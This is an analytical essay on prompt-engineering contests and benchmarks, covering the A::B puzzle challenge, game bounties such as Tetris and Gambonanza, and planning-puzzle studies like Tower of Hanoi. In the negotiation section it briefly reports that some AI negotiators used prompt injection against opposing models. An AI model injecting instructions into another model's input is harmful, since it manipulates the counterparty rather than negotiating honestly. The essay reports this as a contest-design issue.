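Other entrants changed the notation. The symbols A# and #A contain the same two characters, and a model that reads text in chunks may have trouble identifying where one symbol ends and the next begins. *A::B prompting challenge* (mmasias, 2024) copies a page by another user, paolobrasolin. The prompt on that page uses two made-up languages, FOOBAR for input and output and BAZQUX for the working. In BAZQUX the four symbols become A, B, Y and Z, so "A# #B becomes #B A#" turns into "AY becomes YA". The model translates the puzzle, scans from left to right for a rule that applies, marks the pair with brackets, rewrites it, and finally translates the result back. *HVM Prompt #5*, by janniks, replaces the # with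 a musical note and the spaces with shaded blocks. It divides the string into pairs, applies the rules inside each pair, then shifts the divisions by one place and repeats. The prompt includes four long worked examples and promises a $200 tip.

Changing the notation is an unusual kind of help because it adds no knowledge or method. A trader in *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* renamed the symbols A, B, C and D, added a few instructions, and found that GPT-4 made only one mistake. This was a single trial, but if new names help this much, some of the early failures were due to the notation rather than to reasoning. Making the task easier to read looks like ordinary elicitation.

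An early attempt by cschubiner, in *VictorTaelin prompt challenge*, has the model propose two moves at each step, score how well each would shorten the string, and choose between them. The scoring and choosing couldn't have helped, because every legal move leads to the same final string in the same number of steps. The prompt also has the model check that each move is legal, which could have been useful.

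The choice of model mattered as much as any of this. In an early trial of the prompt that choltha adapted, GPT-4 Turbo solved 5 of 10 puzzles and Claude 3 Opus solved all 10. choltha spent a long time trying to get the contest prompt to work on Claude 3 Sonnet, the cheaper model in the same family, and never reached 10 of 12. So success also depended heavily on how accurately the model could follow the procedure in the prompt.

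### Did Taelin move the goalposts?

Some people thought they had refuted Taelin when a model solved the seven-symbol instance in his tweet. cschubiner's prompt, for example, is about that string. Taelin replied that he had typed it only as an example and apologised to anyone who took it as the challenge. In the contest rules, he also called his original statement "absolutely wrong", since GPTs could obviously solve seven-symbol puzzles.

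The entrants' reading was reasonable, because the tweet's instruction was to show people "this prompt", and the prompt ended with that string. But a claim about a puzzle normally covers the puzzle in general, and a single fixed instance is a poor test because one lucky run can solve it. The published $10,000 offer was for random 12-symbol strings, so nobody who read it lost a chance at the prize because of the change. The example was also hard for its length. It takes seven steps, slightly more than an average 12-symbol puzzle, so a prompt that solved it reliably would already have been most of the way to solving random ones.

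A bigger limitation was that the contest could refute Taelin's tweet but not his broader claim. He said he wanted to show that GPTs "will never be able to perform long symbolic manipulations", which he thought necessary for learning new concepts and proving hard theorems. But he also said he had picked 12 symbols to make a win possible, and that a win wouldn't mean GPTs could solve the puzzle in general. He predicted that no GPT would ever manage 20 symbols without running code.

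Twenty symbols isn't a big jump, though. These puzzles take 12.9 steps on average, close to the 11 or 12 that the contest's puzzles needed if the testing program spread them evenly. Each step does require copying a longer string, and the hardest cases need up to 100 steps. A model that gets 99.1% of steps right would complete 100 steps without error about 40% of the time. That is a serious drop, but the success rate falls gradually as puzzles get longer, with no sudden limit at 20 symbols.

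### Code as text, and whether following a procedure counts

The rules banned running code but explicitly allowed code in the prompt. One entrant got correct answers from ChatGPT, and choltha then pointed out that ChatGPT's code interpreter, a built-in tool that runs programs, might have solved the puzzle. The entrant asked whether pasting the same code into the prompt would have been allowed. Another commenter, mateon1, said yes, as long as nothing ran it.

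The prompt in Meta-Sean (2024) contains a Python function called "feeltheagi" and one worked trace of its output, and it presents the puzzle to Claude 3 Opus as the function's input. If a computer ran the function, it would split the puzzle into single characters and then search for two-character symbols such as A#. It would never find one, so it would return every puzzle unchanged. The trace shows the correct moves anyway, so a model that imitated it would have been following what the code was meant to do.

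mgraczyk (2024) wrote the most complete procedure of all, with 25 rules in Python-like pseudocode. The model keeps track of the part of the string it has dealt with, the pair it is looking at and the part still to come, and it must apply exactly one rule at a time. The rules cover every case, including each pair that needs no change. They too would fail on a computer. In 17 of them, stray quotation marks make the condition compare the word "reverse" with the word "false", which can never match. A person reading the rules would hardly notice.

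These mistakes clarify the difference between pasting code and running it. A computer executes code exactly as written and never loses its place, while a language model treats it as a description, so the model can follow the intended procedure despite an obvious mistake in the code but may still make an error at any step. mateon1 sketched a prompt in the form of a Linux terminal, with imaginary functions that pick a pair and rewrite it, and found that two Mixtral models couldn't follow it and kept rewriting pairs that weren't facing each other. Pasted code is therefore a solution procedure like any other, and the contest was consistent in allowing it.

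It is harder to settle whether following a supplied procedure amounts to reasoning, and Taelin's own arguments support both answers. He compared the puzzle to addition and long division, which schools teach to children step by step, and nobody says a child can't divide just because a teacher explained the method. By that standard, a model that carries out the moves correctly has done what he said it couldn't. But he also dismissed connecting a GPT to Wolfram|Alpha, because that service only collects solutions designed by humans and wouldn't help with new problems. The same objection applies to a prompt with ten worked examples and a numbering scheme, which a human also designed.

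The comparison with children is the better one for this puzzle, because the rules already tell the solver what to do. The successful prompts gave the model a way of keeping records, but it still had to make every move. This is good evidence against the claim that GPTs can't carry out a dozen symbolic steps, but much weaker evidence against Taelin's other claim, that a GPT can't reason about something new. An entrant had already worked out how the model should organise its work and tested the result. If a model had devised the numbering scheme itself after reading the four rules, that would have been direct evidence against the second claim.

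As in the multiplication contest, a size limit can't separate these cases. A later contest on LessWrong, *my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, restricts content instead. Entrants must get Claude to fill in blanks in classical Greek without errors, and they can't use any knowledge of Greek themselves. Telling Claude the correct answer is "definitely cheating", while giving it wrong answers or telling it how often people succeed is only somewhat cheating. This rule restricts the help directly, but it relies on entrants' honesty and judgement, whereas anyone can count tokens once the organiser has named a tokenizer.

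### The bare prompt

The betting market *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* ruled out prompt engineering. It required the text from Taelin's tweet word for word, with only the puzzle changed, and puzzles of at least 20 symbols, and it didn't allow the model to use tools. This left the four rules and one short worked example, without the numbering, new notation and other additions. When one trader argued that Opus had already solved the puzzle, others replied that it had needed a specialised prompt, which one of them called "comically long and verbose". Even so, before OpenAI released GPT-5, the market put the chance of success at 79%.

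Taelin's contest tested what a model can do with the best general prompt, while the market's question is closer to what a model does by default. Because the text is fixed, nobody can blame a failure on poor effort by the prompt's author, but the text itself could still be at fault. Taelin wrote it to show that models fail, and its notation may have caused some of the failures.

Tests of later models on similar tasks give a rough idea of how those models would do on the A::B challenge. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used programs to generate problems that are easy but tedious for people, with settings that make them longer or more complicated. The models included OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which write out reasoning before they answer. None of the models could solve any of the tasks once the settings were high enough. That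 would fit Taelin's view that models are weak at long chains of simple steps, but it doesn't show a limit at any particular length, and the designers were looking for tasks that behaved this way.

In June 2026, several models got the nine-digit multiplication right, which takes 81 one-digit products plus the additions when done the ordinary way. A 20-symbol A::B puzzle takes 13 moves on average and never more than 100. The tasks differ, and A::B's notation is still awkward, but it would be surprising if models that can do the multiplication couldn't also solve most 20-symbol puzzles from Taelin's original text.

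## Game bounties: fixed turns, no state-specific hints, no game-specific logic

In the A::B challenge, any legal move was a good one. In most games a player can know every rule and still lose, so advice on strategy helps much more. Games also last many turns, and a person who passes messages between the game and the model can add a little help on each turn. Organisers of game contests have tried to write rules against both kinds of help.

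### Fixed turns

In 2023, a user called Mira asked on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, whether anyone would find a prompt that lets GPT-4 solve easy Sudoku puzzles. An entry had to consist of introductory text followed by a series of fixed turns. Others reused these rules. When an unidentified model called gpt2-chatbot appeared in 2024, Manifold's *What is true about gpt2-chatbot* included the same Sudoku question about it, and traders put the chance of success at roughly one in five.

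Manifold's *Will anyone prompt a GPT model to play "Colossal Cave Adventure" well* borrowed the rule and explained it more fully. Colossal Cave Adventure is a 1976 text game in which the player types commands of one or two words to explore a cave and carry treasures back to the starting room. The most common version has 15 treasures, and returning five counted as playing well. After the introduction, the only text that could vary from turn to turn was the game's output. A script should be able to pass messages back and forth without a human.

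The organiser made an exception for simple facts such as the current inventory or the name of the room, because a human player could get them by typing a command. Hints about the current state of the game were not allowed. Some invented examples show how this works:

| Text | Under the fixed-turn rule |
|---|---|
| "Type your next command," in every turn | Allowed, because it never changes |
| "You are carrying a lamp and a cage," in every turn, kept up to date | Allowed, because the player could ask the game |
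| "The rod frightens the bird, so drop the rod," in the turn when the model meets the bird | Barred as a hint about the current state |
| The same sentence about the rod, in the introduction | Allowed, because the introduction is the same in every game |

The last line is a serious loophole. Colossal Cave has the same map and treasures in every game, so an introduction could contain a complete walkthrough, and a script could then run the whole game without any changing hints. A Sudoku contest can avoid this by using a new puzzle each time. The organiser's stated aim, "to test the capabilities of an unaided neural network", would presumably exclude a walkthrough, but the fixed-turn rule doesn't. A model may also have read walkthroughs of such an old game during training.

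Even the game's own output can give too much help. If a Sudoku script reported whether each digit was correct, the model could solve any puzzle by trial and error, with at most eight wrong guesses per empty cell. A script that only shows the updated board doesn't reveal whether a digit is correct. *Sudoku-Bench* (2025) has a format like this, in which the model places digits and the script returns the board. Its puzzles are mostly variants with extra constraints, and in May 2025 the best models solved fewer than 15% of them.

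*Sudoku-Bench* describes those models as "unaided", but the prompt in Sakana AI's *Sudoku Benchmark Run Details* includes tips. One is to look for values that the constraints force. Another is that the next placement on a mostly filled board may be easy, such as a "naked single", a cell where only one digit can go. The text is the same for every puzzle, so it satisfies the fixed-turn rule, but the second tip is useful only in certain positions. The help is small because the model still has to recognise those positions and find the digit.

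In the comments on Manifold's *Will there be any text-based task that most humans can solve*, a trader proposed stricter rules for testing whether ordinary people could solve an easy Sudoku. Testers could explain the rules of the puzzle, but solvers could have no tutorials, training or strategy guides. The tip about naked singles would probably break that rule. Contests could also allow such tips and report their effect separately, as *Mainstream AI Agents in a Logic Number Puzzle Contest* does by listing ChatGPT's default and a version with "extra prompt text" as separate modes.

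### Tetris: advice allowed, other software banned

Two researchers tested how well models could play Tetris from screenshots and then offered a bounty for a better prompt. *Benchmarking various multimodal LLMs' ability to play Tetris* reports their results as the average number of pieces placed before the game ended, instead of the normal score, completed lines, because the models almost never completed any.

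| Model and moves per screenshot | Basic prompt | Two worked examples | Step-by-step analysis | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, one move | 13.2 | not tested | 13.1 | not tested |
| GPT-4V, several moves | 19.6 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| Gemini Pro Vision, one move | 14.4 | 12.4 | 11.36 | 16.04 |
| Gemini Pro Vision, several moves | 11.08 | 19.52 | 11.76 | 19.96 |
| LLaVA-13b, several moves | 8.6 | not tested | 10.7 | not tested |

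Random moves placed about 11.5 pieces. Two worked examples raised Gemini's score from about that level to 19.52 when it gave several moves at once, but worked examples lowered GPT-4V's score from 19.6 to 16.5. GPT-4V gained more from planning several moves at once than from any of the extra text.

A standard Tetris board is 20 rows high, and a piece lying flat takes up at most two rows, so a single stack of flat pieces holds about ten. Two stacks hold about 20, which is close to GPT-4V's best score, and the researchers noticed that GPT-4V tended to build two towers. Three stacks would hold about 30.

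The bounty required an improvement of about that size. The repository set the threshold at ten pieces more than the best existing prompt, while Manifold's *Will a prompt for Tetris be found* (2024) listed slightly lower thresholds of 30.2 pieces for GPT-4V and 27.96 for Gemini. The bounty paid $2 per piece placed, up to $200. The market was on whether either model would average more than 30 pieces.

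The market's rules banned moving any part of the reasoning into other software, but they didn't ban advice on strategy. An entrant could have written "Build three stacks, on the left, in the middle and on the right, and always add to the lowest." By the estimate above, a model that followed this would come close to the 30-piece bar without completing a line, and would need only a rough estimate of each stack's height. A win with such a prompt would have been weak evidence that GPT-4V could fit Tetris pieces together.

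The scope of the ban on other software is also unclear. Suppose a program turns each screenshot into a text grid. It doesn't choose moves, but it does a large part of the task by reading the board, since GPT-4V often misidentified the falling piece. A contest about vision should ban that program, while a contest about planning could reasonably allow it. A program that lists every possible landing place takes over more of the task, and one that also ranks them leaves the model with almost nothing to do. The organisers invited entrants to ask about doubtful cases, which is sensible for a small bounty.

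Nobody qualified, and the market resolved NO at the end of 2024. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May, didn't count. The lack of a winner is fairly weak evidence that no prompt would have worked, because a prompt that just qualified would have earned about $60. An entry needed at least ten games, and each GPT-4V game cost the researchers about a dollar. Taelin had offered far more money for a puzzle that was much cheaper to test.

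### A complete solution in one sentence

In the Numbers Game, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 10 to a running total, and the first to reach 30 or more wins. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be at least a tiny bit strategic* was about how well GPT-5 would play it. The organiser wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were terrible and made unforced mistakes essentially every time.

You can solve the game by working backwards from 30. A player who leaves the total at 19 will win, because the opponent must bring it to between 20 and 29, and the player can then reach 30. A player who leaves it at 8 can reach 19 on the next turn, because the opponent must bring it to between 9 and 18. So the first player should start with 8, then answer each number x with 11 − x, taking the total to 19 and then 30.

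A commenter on the market page gave this strategy in one sentence: start with 8, then make each pair of numbers add up to 11. With that sentence in the prompt, the first player needs no foresight at all. Weaker hints leave more for the model to do:

| Hint | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| "Think ahead before you choose." | Work out the whole strategy |
| "Work backwards from 30." | Find 19 and 8, and how to reach them |
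| "Don't leave the total between 20 and 29 if you can avoid it." | Find 8 as the opening move, and 19 as the next target |
| "Start with 8, then make each pair of moves sum to 11." | Subtract a number from 11 |

The longest of these four hints has 13 words, so any realistic limit on prompt length would allow them all. The organiser avoided the problem by fixing the prompt and promising not to hint at strategies. GPT-5 was to play 20 games against an opponent who chose numbers at random.

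The success condition was worded much less carefully. The market would resolve YES if GPT-5 "does not make unforced mistakes" of this kind "in 90% or more" of the games. A commenter asked whether that meant playing at least 90% of the games without a mistake, or just more than 10%. The first reading requires 18 clean games out of 20 and the second requires three. Only the first tests strategy, because a player choosing at random gets through about 28% of games without an unforced mistake, and so would pass the second test about 95% of the time and the first practically never.

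The organiser of the market on text-based tasks, by contrast, let entrants give a model the best prompt anyone could find, including a full algorithm, because people would get an hour of private teaching from an expert. The organiser cited the six-digit multiplication contest as an example of what was allowed. Under this standard the winning sentence is a fair hint, since any tutor would give it to a pupil. Allowing it makes the comparison with humans fairer, but the Numbers Game would then test only whether each side can follow the tutor's instruction.

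The same organiser counted a task as solved if the model got three out of five problems right. One trader objected that, in practice, this doesn't count as being able to do a task. The trader's company had tried using language models to interpret date ranges, and they got at most about 80% right, when the company needed at least 99%.

### When the strategy prompt is the entry

In the *Negotiation Challenge*, a contest run by the investment firm Paradigm, the entrant's whole task is to write a strategy. Entrants write up to 2,000 characters of advice for a Gemini model, which then bargains with a standard opponent over books, hats and balls. Each side is given its own values for the items but not the other side's. They have five rounds to agree on a split, and every offer comes with a message that the opponent can read.

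A player's score for a deal is the value of the items it gets divided by the highest value it could have got. If there is no deal, both sides get −0.5. The entrant's final score is the average over ten games. The software already gives Gemini the rules and its own valuations, and the entrant's job is "to tell it how to negotiate".

Every entrant uses the same model, so differences in score come from the prompts and from luck. Luck can matter a lot, since a prompt that averages 90% when it reaches a deal will fall to 76% overall if one of the ten games ends without a deal.

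Paradigm's two sets of results show why a contest like this needs a held-out test. The top online score was 93.4%, from an entrant who made 61 attempts. For an in-person event, Paradigm rescored all the qualifying prompts on new games generated from a fresh random seed, and the winner scored 84.2%. One user, omertix, appears in both sets with a prompt of exactly 1,794 characters, which scored 87.1% online and 75.1% on the new games. If this was the same prompt, much of the online score was probably luck or tuning to particular games.

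Longer prompts weren't reliably better, although the shortest, at 663 characters, scored lowest. On the fresh games, a prompt of 967 characters scored 78.9%, while one of 1,999 characters scored 65.5%.

Paradigm's *Automated Research Hackathon* listed negotiation beside two challenges that asked for Python code, with $3,000 in prizes for the online challenges. This treats the prompt much like a program that the entrant writes. In another Paradigm contest, entrants write the finished text themselves. They describe a pen in 140 characters, and the score is the median price that 15 AI buyers would pay. Human help isn't unfair there, because the models only evaluate the description.

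A strategy contest can still have cheating, but of a different kind. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large competition between AI negotiators in which some used prompt injection, which is text written so that the opposing model mistakes it for an instruction. The winning agent combined traditional preparation for negotiation with methods specific to AI. Prompts in these contests are clearly meant to include ordinary advice, such as to prepare well, but the organiser has to decide separately whether manipulating the other model's input counts as negotiating.

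### Gambonanza and the ban on game-specific logic

Christopher Chedeau, a programmer who blogs as vjeux, has offered $10,000 for an AI that can beat the video game Gambonanza by itself, without prior knowledge of the game. Gambonanza is turn-based and inspired by chess, with some randomness in each run. Chedeau beat it in about two hours the first time he played.

The AI may only look at the screen and use the mouse, but it can write and run code as it plays. Nobody may help once the game starts. Entrants can prepare any program, prompt or scaffold beforehand, as long as it "doesn't encode game-specific logic". This condition closes the loophole in the Colossal Cave rules, since a walkthrough in the introduction is specific to the game.

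The same distinction applies to internet searches. The AI can look up how to build a chess optimiser, a program that searches for good chess moves, but not strategies for Gambonanza's own mechanics. A Manifold market on Lonpos, a piece-fitting puzzle, was more permissive. A model could study solved examples online, as long as it then produced new solutions itself and didn't just copy ten pictures.

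"Game-specific logic" is clear at the extremes but harder to apply in between. These invented entries test it:

| Prepared before the game | Likely ruling |
|---|---|
| "After each click, take a screenshot and check what changed." | Allowed, since it would help in almost any game |
| "Before moving, list which of your pieces the opponent could capture." | Probably allowed as ordinary chess advice |
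| A chess program with adjustable pieces and board size | Probably allowed, because the AI must still discover the settings |
| The same program with Gambonanza's special rules built in | Barred |
| "The button that ends your turn is at the lower right." | Probably barred as prior knowledge, though it is hardly "logic" |
| Notes the AI wrote while practising the game last week | Barred as prior knowledge, even though no human wrote them |

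A useful test is whether the entrant would have written the same thing without knowing which game the AI would play. The advice about screenshots clearly passes. The advice about captures may not, because it is general chess knowledge that the entrant chose after learning that Gambonanza resembles chess. Chedeau seems willing to allow it, given his rule on searches.

The surest way to enforce this would be to collect the prompts before naming the game. ARC-AGI-3 goes further and hides the games' rules from the player. Chedeau similarly reserves the right to switch to another game if models start learning Gambonanza's rules and strategies in training. But an entrant can still try many prompts on Gambonanza and submit whichever one wins. Every line of that prompt might be general, even though the entrant chose it using results from this game.

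Chedeau asks for the whole conversation, the starting prompts and programs, any code from the winning run and a record of that run. These should be enough to catch a hidden walkthrough, but they wouldn't show how many runs had failed. A setup that wins one time in 20 could still collect the money if its owner kept trying. Such a win would still show that an AI can beat the game without help specific to it, which is all the challenge requires. Chedeau hasn't announced a winner, and the offer has no expiry date.

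## Planning puzzles: what happens when the model is handed the algorithm

In the Numbers Game, a player given one sentence of advice only has to subtract. But on some puzzles, models have failed even when researchers put a complete procedure in the prompt. These experiments help separate knowing a procedure from carrying it out, two abilities that a prompt contest usually tests together.

### Stacking blocks with more and more specific advice

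Blocksworld is an old test problem for planning programs. Lettered blocks stand on a table, some on top of others, and the solver moves one block at a time until they match a goal arrangement. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether prompts could teach GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to solve these problems. Their prompts ranged from advice for any problem to worked examples for one narrow type of problem.

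They compared most of the prompts on a very easy type of problem, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The solver only has to find the bottom block in the goal and add the others in the order given. The table shows accuracy on 261 of these problems.

| Prompt | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
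| "Let's think step by step" | Any problem | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples that justify each action and give the resulting state | Any planning problem in the same formal language | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples that put every block on the table, then build the goal | All of Blocksworld | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples that build one stack from the table | Only this type of problem | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

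An even narrower prompt covered only stacks in alphabetical order, where a model can succeed by adding the next letter until it runs out of blocks.

Stechly and colleagues write that only the most specific prompt came anywhere near the large improvement, but their figures don't quite support this. The prompt with a method for all of Blocksworld achieved most of the gain for GPT-4, and for Claude it beat the narrower prompt. The two most general prompts did almost nothing, though, so the models did need a method for moving blocks.

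Accuracy fell drastically as the stacks grew taller, whichever prompt the models had. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, while the test stacks had up to 20. A person who had learned to stack three blocks in order could also stack 20. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns in the examples and hadn't learned a general procedure. On this view, much of the credit for a success belongs to the person who found examples close enough to the test.

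They also argued that the failures didn't come from small errors adding up. In another test, models had to simplify long bracketed sums in which every intermediate result was a single digit. Every model got all 118 possible one-digit calculations right when asked them separately, yet accuracy still fell on long expressions. But long expressions also require a model to find the right bracket and copy everything else correctly, which the separate questions didn't test. Later experiments found that copying can be the hard part.

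A coin-flipping test gave a different result. The model had to say whether a coin was heads up after several people had either flipped it or left it alone. "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy from 56% to 96%. Worked examples did little better, at 99%, and even examples with incorrect reasoning gave 97%. The prompt was clearly eliciting something GPT-4-Turbo could already do, whereas in Blocksworld the prompt had to supply a method, which the model then applied unreliably.

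### *The Illusion of Thinking*

By 2025, AI companies had released reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested several of them on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules (*The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025).

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where reasoning models broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
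| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from the first peg to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 | From 7 or 8 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers by sliding or jumping forwards into the one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for N = 3 | 3 pairs |
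| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks from two stacks into one interleaved stack | Roughly proportional to N | By 30 blocks |

The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, and V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. Each could write up to 64,000 tokens. The researchers also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. A solution could be longer than necessary, but a single illegal move made it a failure.

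On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but as the puzzles got larger, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to nearly zero. Just before accuracy fell that low, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they had plenty of tokens left.

The researchers then pasted an algorithm into the prompt. For the Tower of Hanoi, it was the standard recursive method: move the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, then move the N − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks take 2^N − 1 moves. Given this method, the models did no better and broke down at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising because following an algorithm should take much less computation than discovering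 one.

The result is less surprising if the models already knew the algorithm. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so pasting in the method may have added as little as Carpenter's times tables did. To answer this objection, the researchers repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no real improvement.

But the Checker Jumping "algorithm" was only a search in which the model tries every possible move from left to right and goes back whenever it gets stuck. With two checkers of each colour, anyone who follows it literally reaches a dead end after two moves, because both red checkers slide right and block the blue ones. The model must then undo those moves and remember what it has tried. This pseudocode adds almost nothing to the task rules, so the second test is weak evidence about whether a real solution procedure would have helped.

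### Answers that don't fit and crossings that can't be made

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came out the same month. Lawsen, who credited Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the design of the experiments had caused many of the failures. His first complaint was that the answers soon become very long, because each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens in the required format.

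| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Fits in 64,000 tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 | No |

With 13 disks, even a model that knew every move would fail under any prompt that required it to list the moves in that format. The practical limit may have been lower, because the prompt asked models to include a complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their working. A model that listed the moves once there and once in its answer would need about 82,000 tokens for 12 disks, so it could manage at most 11.

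Token limits had also cut off some A::B entries, but those entrants could ask the model for shorter working. That would not be enough in the Tower of Hanoi, because the answer itself is too long to fit within the limit.

Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat that holds three people can't take six or more pairs across under the rules. A model that correctly called one of these puzzles impossible would have scored zero.

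His third argument was that models succeeded when they could answer with a program. He asked for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote one with "very high accuracy", using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give reliable figures.

This shows that the models knew the procedure, but not that they could carry it out, because a computer would make all 32,767 moves. It is also weak evidence of planning, since the program is the same for 15 disks as for three, and models had probably seen many copies of it in training. Shojaee and colleagues made a similar point in a revised version of their paper. They compared tool use to a student using software in an exam on integration by hand, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether the student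 can do the work.

### Wrong moves long before the limit

Shojaee and colleagues accepted some of the criticism. Their revised version leaves out River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. Neither change affects the main result, because the models were already failing at three pairs and at seven or eight disks.

They also looked at where the first wrong move came. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 of 255, about 400 tokens into the list. With ten, it usually came within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The output limit can't directly explain mistakes this early.

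Lawsen's argument about length was stronger in an early version, which assumed that models wrote out the whole list again at every step. That would have used up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, about where the failures began. After readers objected, he corrected the calculation to the one in the table and acknowledged that most models failed well before the limit. He then argued that models were choosing to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

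Some failures may well be lists that stop early, and a contest should count those separately. But the moves in such a list are correct up to the point where it stops, while Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves. They have the stronger argument on this point for the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles and the largest sizes.

Small errors could also add up over many moves, as in the multiplication and A::B contests. To solve eight disks half the time, a model must get each move right about 99.7% of the time. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate must have been higher on the longer puzzles, because its success fell more steeply than a constant rate would produce. A constant rate that cut success on eight disks to 2% would also cut it to about 62% on five, where the model was nearly perfect.

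Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. When a model produces the next token, its attention mechanism has to pick out the relevant parts of the text so far. They suggest that small errors in this process accumulate as the text grows, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. For a task of length c, their formula for accuracy is

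accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

Here r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of different ways to go wrong, γ is the incomplete gamma function and Γ is the ordinary gamma function. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). If a model gets all 100 moves right half the time, this version predicts 94% success at 50 moves and 16% at 200, while a constant error rate per move would give 71% and 25%. Accuracy stays high for longer and then falls faster, as it did in the Apple experiments.

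They tested the formula on eight tasks, including the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. They shuffled the disks' labels so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution, and they supplied a simple rule for finding which disk to move at move n. The position of the last 1 in the binary form of n, counted from the right, gives the disk's rank by size, starting with the smallest. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 still broke down as c increased, and their accuracy followed the predicted curve.

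This theory also fits a result that seems to count against random slips as the explanation. Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1 at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from its choice of tokens, and it failed slightly earlier than before. Errors in the attention mechanism would remain at temperature zero.

But the formula has two adjustable numbers for each model and prompt, so a good fit doesn't prove that the mechanism is right. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Both papers report that the models couldn't reliably execute a procedure they had been given. The Apple researchers count this as a limit on reasoning, while Raju and Netrapalli call it noise, since their rule leaves nothing to reason out. In a prompt contest, then, supplying a procedure doesn't guarantee success, and a model's failure to execute one is weak evidence about whether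 it could have found the procedure on its own.

Similar breakdowns appear in later models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues take abrupt drops as a sign that models are matching patterns, since real algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually.

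The Tower of Hanoi can't support that inference. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a solver that understood the puzzle perfectly but had a small error rate would show an abrupt drop in accuracy. Utsho and colleagues make this calculation themselves. They also define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, so any declining curve would have one.

### A million moves, one at a time

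If long texts cause the errors, an obvious remedy is to keep every text short. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with a scaffold called MAKER. It solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI.

MAKER calls the model afresh for every move. Each call, or "agent", receives the rules of the puzzle, a solved three-disk example, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a procedure. In slightly shortened form, the procedure is:

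- If the previous move didn't move disk 1, move disk 1 one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1.

The agent replies with one move and the resulting position, which the scaffold passes to the next agent. No agent has to plan ahead or remember anything. This procedure is also much easier to follow than the recursive one in the Apple test, where the model had to track unfinished jobs inside other jobs.

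The scaffold then reduces errors by voting. It calls the model repeatedly on the same move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

GPT-4.1 mini got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong, so without voting it would have made about 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle. Voting with k = 3 lowers the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion, and the chance of any mistake in the full solution to about 0.1%.

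MAKER also discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning. Its format check rejected any position in which a disk was missing or appeared twice, but didn't test whether a move was legal. Chedeau's Gambonanza rules would presumably have barred even this small amount of game-specific logic.

Three calls per move add up to more than three million calls. Even if every reply had been only 256 tokens, the length of a short one the researchers print, the total would have been about 800 million tokens. A plain list of the moves needs only about 10 million.

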